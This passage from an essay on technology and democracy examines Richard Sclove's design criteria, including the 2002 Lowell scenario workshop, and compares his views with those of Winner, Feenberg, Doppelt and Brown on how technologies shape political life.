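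In 2010 Sclove reported some preliminary evidence, from papers he wrote in 1998, that ordinary Danish-style scenario workshops already tend to draw people's attention to how technologies affect social and political relationships. This is encouraging for the workshops, but if people notice these effects without the list of criteria, the list has less to add.

The fullest trial was a workshop in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 2002, again partly funded by the National Science Foundation. It fits the project's plans so closely that it probably grew out of them. Seventy residents, including business and government representatives, technical experts and members of citizens' groups, spent two days considering how to make the city greener without weakening its democracy. Sclove, one of the organizers, had turned the criteria into nearly twenty questions, and Dane Netherton of the University of Massachusetts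 Lowell had made them easier to use by adding everyday examples. The question about exporting harm, for instance, included the example of Lowell sending its rubbish to be burned downwind of the city. Other questions were about whether a technology would affect people's ability to form groups, or require state or federal involvement.

Participants applied the questions to the experts' stories, then to their own visions and plans. To keep the work manageable, the organizers gave each person only one or two questions. Everyone also answered a final question about what would go wrong if the whole scenario came true. Afterwards, the participants assessed the questions. They presented their conclusions at city hall, where the mayor and city planners seemed eager to use them.

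Lowell is good evidence that ordinary residents can use the criteria, at least as questions. Sclove called the method "somewhat cumbersome" but workable, and claimed only that it proved the concept. His account does not describe any design that the residents changed because of a question, or anything the city later built differently. There was also no comparison group without the questions, which would have helped to show what they added, especially given his earlier findings about ordinary workshops. Dividing the list among the participants also avoided the hardest part of using it, which is weighing the criteria against each other. Someone whose only question concerns economic diversity never has to decide how much of it to give up for fairness, so that weighing would have had to happen in the group's discussion.

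### Wider participation, little use of the criteria

By 2010 Sclove had counted at least 16 American adaptations of European methods for participatory technology assessment, in which lay citizens help judge a technology's likely effects. Fourteen drew on the consensus conference, and only Lowell's was based on the scenario workshop. Of the four he describes at length, Lowell's is the only one in which he reports that people used the democratic questions.

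The others were often impressive as exercises in public participation. In 2008, 74 people in six states discussed technologies for enhancing human abilities, and the share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%. In September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries debated climate policy on the same day, and 89% wanted rich countries to cut emissions by 25% to 40% or more from 1990 levels by 2020. These results suggest that lay people can learn about a complex subject and reach judgements that differ from their earlier views or their governments' policies. They provide no evidence on whether the criteria lead to better choices.

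In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove argued for a successor to the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency Congress closed in 1995. The old office usually studied one class of technology at a time. By his count, only one of its 41 publications in 1994 examined the interaction of several classes in a reasonably comprehensive way. Inviting interest groups to advise would not have fixed this. He imagined a committee studying suburban cars and air conditioning, with members from a consumer organization, a trade union, an environmental group and several business associations. They would raise reasonable concerns about prices, wages, pollution and zoning, but probably no member would mention that neighbours might stop talking to one another.

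His main remedy was to add lay citizens, and he also wanted their conclusions to reach someone with power. He suggested that any government body commissioning a panel should delay its decision until it had the results and then respond to them formally, as some British local authorities had agreed to do by contract. His design criteria are less prominent in the report. Its main list of criteria is for the new assessment body and covers matters such as public participation, non-partisanship and transparency, while the questions from Lowell are in an appendix. In a note, Sclove insists that judging the procedure of an exercise is "crucial, but not sufficient", because evaluators should also check whether it helped people consider how technologies affect the structure of democracy. He still wanted those effects examined, but the executive summary has much more about participation.

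The practical result was Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a network of universities, science museums and policy organizations. In a later presentation, ECAST (2012) traced its launch to the April 2010 event where Sclove presented the report, and described its mission as supporting better-informed decisions. In 2014 ECAST held public forums for NASA on NASA's plans to study and capture asteroids. The forums gave NASA an informed public view of its options, but they did not test the criteria.

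Sclove had also found other reformers too concerned with procedure. In the 2010 report he discussed Peer to Patent, a programme started by the law professor Beth Simone Noveck, in which outside volunteers help officials examine patent applications. He agreed that it could make examination faster and better informed, but objected that this would not settle whether the patents benefit society. He credited Noveck with acknowledging this problem. Noveck later interviewed him about *Democracy and Technology* and asked him to look ahead another 25 years. The interview's abstract presents the book as a forerunner of today's debate about AI ethics and emphasizes its call for ways to let ordinary people help govern technology, but does not mention the design criteria.

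## Where Sclove differs from Winner, Feenberg and other theorists

Many theorists of technology share Sclove's wish for public participation, but few have written a list of criteria. Langdon Winner, a friend of Sclove's, agreed with him about most things but distrusted long lists of criteria. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg expects more from the people a technology affects than from any theorist's standards. Mark Brown, a political theorist, defends elected representatives and experts against the view that they are a poor substitute for direct participation.

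### How are technologies political?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) distinguished two ways a technology can be political. The design of some technologies settles an issue in a particular community, and a different design would have settled it differently. Other technologies require certain relations of power, or at least suit them much better than the alternatives, and redesigning these technologies makes little difference.

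Winner's best-known example of a design that settled an issue is the 200 or so low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner took his account from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who built the parkways. Caro claimed that Moses chose the height to keep out buses, and so the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them. This limited their access to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park.

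In "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged Robert Caro's story that Robert Moses built low bridges to keep buses off his parkways. The rules already banned buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to exclude them, and buses could take other roads. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found some support for Caro. Bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of about nine feet, compared with just over ten on two similar parkways north of the city. But a twelve-foot bus would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of the three parkways.

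Moses's motive is therefore uncertain, and the bridges probably excluded fewer people than Winner implied. His general point still holds, because a legislature can lift a ban on buses quickly, but somebody has to pay to rebuild the bridges. The point also doesn't depend on bad intentions. Winner also described the mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. The harvester also suits Sclove's purposes better than the bridges do, since nobody in Ibieca intended people to stop using the washbasin.

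Nuclear weapons are Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular form of power, because any state that has them, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control them. He made a weaker claim about solar energy, which may suit local control but does not guarantee it. He also separated relations inside a technical system from those in the society around it. A democracy can run its missile bases on authoritarian lines and still hold free elections, as long as authoritarian habits do not spread beyond the bases. Sclove's criterion against authoritarian relations would count against the base itself, and Winner's distinction gives a reason to check its effects on the surrounding society too.

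In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner wrote that "technology in a true sense is legislation", and Brown's *Can technologies represent their publics?* (2007) starts from this line. Winner's 1980 essay explains that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology. Investment and habit then fix what they chose, and it can shape public life for generations, as a country's founding laws do. Sclove's comparison with social structures is looser, because it covers effects that nobody enacted as a law is enacted. Cars, air conditioning and television together drew Americans away from their front porches, though nobody decided that they should. Winner's comparison is more useful for deciding when to act, which is before the first large investment, while Sclove's is more useful for identifying what to examine, which includes everything else a community already uses.

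Winner's 1977 book recommended technologies that non-experts can understand, that do not make people dependent and, as STS Infrastructures' *Autonomous Technology* notes, that are flexible enough to stay within human control. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he proposed that citizens ask who gains and who loses power from any new system, and whether it is compatible with equality, social justice and the common good. A town council could ask those questions about an online shopping network, but it would have to decide for itself what the common good included. Using Sclove's list, it would consider the high street, the town's dependence on distant firms, and the places where residents meet. This extra detail is the main thing a list adds. However, Winner's test of whether ordinary people can understand a system would identify the problem with the sealed electricity meter, which Sclove's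 list largely misses.

Winner thought longer lists were bound to fail. He criticized Robin Clarke, a British advocate of "soft technology", who gave 35 criteria for it and said they formed a coherent system. Winner objected that a technology with one good quality may lack others. Wood-burning stoves are decentralized, but they had badly polluted the air in some places, and some of history's worst sweatshops were labour-intensive. Sclove's list is less vulnerable to this objection because he expects his criteria to conflict and leaves citizens to weigh them.

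The claim that a technology requires a particular form of power is the easiest to test, because one working counterexample refutes it. Winner feared that if plutonium were recycled as reactor fuel, governments would try to prevent its theft by wiretapping and secretly watching nuclear workers and the public. France has separated plutonium on a large scale for decades and remains a democracy. This is evidence against the most drastic version of Winner's fear, but not against a smaller loss of civil liberties around the plants.

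Testing Sclove's claims about gradual damage requires comparing similar places. In "Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?" (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages where mountains happened to block different numbers of television channels. Villagers with better reception watched more, took part in fewer social activities and trusted one another less. But he found no effect on discussion at village meetings or on corruption in a road project. This supports Sclove's belief that a device can weaken the ties between neighbours, but not his further belief that weaker ties harm self-government, at least on those two measures.

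### Is a fair process enough?

Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, argues that engineers can usually solve a problem in several ways, and that social interests help decide which one they choose. The chosen solution becomes part of what he calls a technical code, the standards that define a properly made boiler or machine. People whose interests the code ignores can fight to change it. Managers tend to treat their demands as a cost, but a good redesign can often meet these demands without a lasting loss of efficiency.

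American steamboats are one of his examples. After several deadly explosions in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to make boilers safer. Owners resisted the expense and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, by which time accidents had killed 5,000 people. Once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply, and people soon stopped thinking of safety as an optional extra. British factory owners in the 1840s predicted that losing their child workers would ruin them, but industry adapted.

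If Feenberg is right, cost-benefit analysis can mislead people even about costs, because it estimates a reform's cost before designers have adapted to it. This is a stronger reply to the economists than most of Sclove's. But Feenberg picked reforms that turned out well, and some redesigns stay expensive.

In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, Doppelt accepts that people could have designed technologies differently, but argues that Feenberg cannot say which challenges to them advance democracy. If factory workers win a slightly safer machine and people of another race lose their jobs as a result, the workers have gained power over a technology, but it is not obvious that the change advances democracy.

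Doppelt contrasts two of Feenberg's cases. The French telephone company designed the Minitel, a home terminal, for looking up information, but users turned it into a way to chat with strangers. Disabled Americans campaigned for ramps on pavements and public buildings. Doppelt sees the Minitel as an ordinary case of a company learning what its customers would pay for. He counts the ramps as democratic because they gave disabled people the same access to public life as other citizens, and he would still count them if somebody else had won them. He also objects that showing a factory's machines could have been different does not show that workers have a right to change them, since the owners can say that the machines are their property and the choice is theirs.

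In his reply to Doppelt, Feenberg appeals to a tradition that values the development of human capacities. White workers who used their power to oppress workers of another race would fail that standard, however democratic their procedure. He also denies that process and result diverge as often as Doppelt suggests. Patients with AIDS fought for influence over drug trials because they wanted better care, and people in authority seldom initiate reforms of this kind. He points out that governments already regulate property owners when health, safety or legal rights are at stake. These are fair answers, but "capacities" is a very broad standard, since even chatting to strangers develops some.

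Sclove's criteria are more definite, and they fill part of the gap:

- **Ramps** clearly pass, because they help disadvantaged people to take a full part in public life.
- **Minitel chat** does well on ties beyond the local community. Someone applying the criteria would also want to know whether its users saw less of their neighbours, so the case is more than a matter of marketing.
- **Wider access to AIDS drug trials** helped a stigmatized group, which is also why Doppelt counts it as democratic. The criteria do not say how much access to allow if it makes a trial less informative.
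- **Safer boilers** hardly register, because safety is not on the list. Sclove could call the campaign for them democratic but would have little to say about the boilers.

In Doppelt's imaginary factory, Sclove's criteria would identify the racial inequality but would not settle how many job losses a safer machine would justify. The criteria also do not answer the property objection, although Sclove's Kantian premise might. Under that premise, everyone should have a part in making property law because it binds everyone. Someone who agrees with John Locke that property rights exist before any government will reject the premise.

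A theorist who fills the gap by supplying standards may be deciding matters that belong to citizens. Foltz raised this objection, and Sclove replies that citizens can contest the criteria.

This answers the charge that Sclove would overrule anyone. It is a less convincing answer to the charge that he would influence them, because whoever writes the first draft affects what everyone else notices. Sclove said much the same about electronic town meetings. In Lowell, the residents assessed his questions only after using them. But officials and engineers would influence a meeting without his list too, since they usually arrive with cost estimates and a short list of options. Adding Sclove's questions probably gives citizens more to choose from.

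Some of the criteria also can't be fully open to contest. A town can vote to drop local economic self-reliance and remain as democratic as before, but voting to drop equal influence would undermine the authority of its next vote. Sclove therefore has to treat a few of the criteria more like constitutional rights than suggestions, and the charge of pre-emption is partly true of those. Most democracies accept the same restriction when they make it hard for a majority to take away the vote.

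An experiment could test how much the freedom to amend Sclove's criteria matters. Organizers could give some panels his list, others a rival list written by an economist, and others none, then invite them all to write their own. If the panels that received a list mostly kept it, that freedom would matter little in practice. To test Feenberg's side of the argument, researchers would have to collect redesigns that affected groups had won, including obscure and unsuccessful ones, and find out how often they left other people worse off.

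### Does decentralization help?

Sclove wants towns to control more of their own affairs and depend less on distant firms. Activists in the appropriate technology movement of the 1970s had similar hopes for windmills, solar collectors and small workshops. Winner sympathized with them but thought their strategy naive. They assumed that if they built a better device, other people would copy it and society would gradually change. They paid little attention to the institutions that controlled investment, or to why industry had taken a different path. Winner dated the movement's end to Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980.

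Sclove did not make that mistake, since he wanted taxes, federal trials and a popular movement to demand them. Winner also complained that "decentralization" means little until someone says which centres matter, where they are and how much power they have, and this complaint applies more directly to Sclove. Winner imagined houses heated by solar equipment that General Electric made and Sears distributed. Each household would produce its own energy, but large companies would still control the equipment. The example is still relevant, since the International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. A council applying Sclove's criterion of relative self-reliance would have to decide whether to consider where the electricity is generated or where the panels are made.

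Brown questions the preference for direct participation. He argues that most theorists of technology treat representation as a practical necessity that conflicts with participation, and cites Sclove's book as one example. He thinks representation has its own merits. Representatives have to consider conflicting interests, which encourages citizens to look beyond their own. Citizens who do not have to make the final decision are also freer to criticize it.

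A lay panel can resemble the public closely, but the public has usually not authorized it and cannot vote it out. An elected legislature has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Brown therefore wants societies to combine several kinds of representation. He gives some priority to experts who use their own judgement on the public's behalf, because technologies depend on accumulated skill and are harder to change than laws. Lay participation, public criticism and elections would keep the experts in check.

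Brown's position is closer to Sclove's than it sounds, since the panels Sclove admired advised legislatures and did not replace them. The two differ mainly over how much to trust experts. Brown's argument is strong when a mistake would be dangerous and hard to reverse, but experts tend to miss the effects that worried Sclove.

Brown and Feenberg also doubt that the people with a stake in a technology live in one place, since they may be patients scattered across a country or employees of a multinational company. Matching communities to electoral boundaries, as Sclove wants, works for a bus route but works badly for a power station whose smoke drifts over the next county, because the people there have no vote where the station stands.

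Local majorities can also mistreat people inside their borders. White officials in the American South used local and state power to enforce segregation until Congress and the federal courts stopped them. Disabled people are a minority in nearly every town, and a national law, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, did the most to improve their access to streets and buses.

Sclove proposes federation, and his criterion calls for a decentralized politics that is also egalitarian and globally aware. In a passage excerpted by Elon University, he also hoped computer networks would make communities more accountable to one another.

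Federation deals fairly well with the smoke, because the county downwind gets a say. Oppression is harder, since towns that all neglect their disabled residents have no reason to correct one another. Protecting those residents would require a body that could overrule a town to defend individual rights. Sclove can accept this, since equal influence matters more to his argument than local autonomy. But the body's members would be representatives, so he would need much of what Brown defends.

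Evidence on how well local control works is mixed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described villages that had managed shared pastures and irrigation for centuries. The larger systems often had several layers of organization, much like a federation. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick reported less encouraging results in a 2019 study of open local meetings, based on the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. Speakers were older and more likely to own their homes than other voters, and only about 15% of them supported the housing under discussion. Sclove's preferred panels recruit a cross-section of residents, which should reduce this bias. A town could test this by putting the same proposal to a panel, an open meeting and its elected council, and comparing who gains and who loses from each decision.
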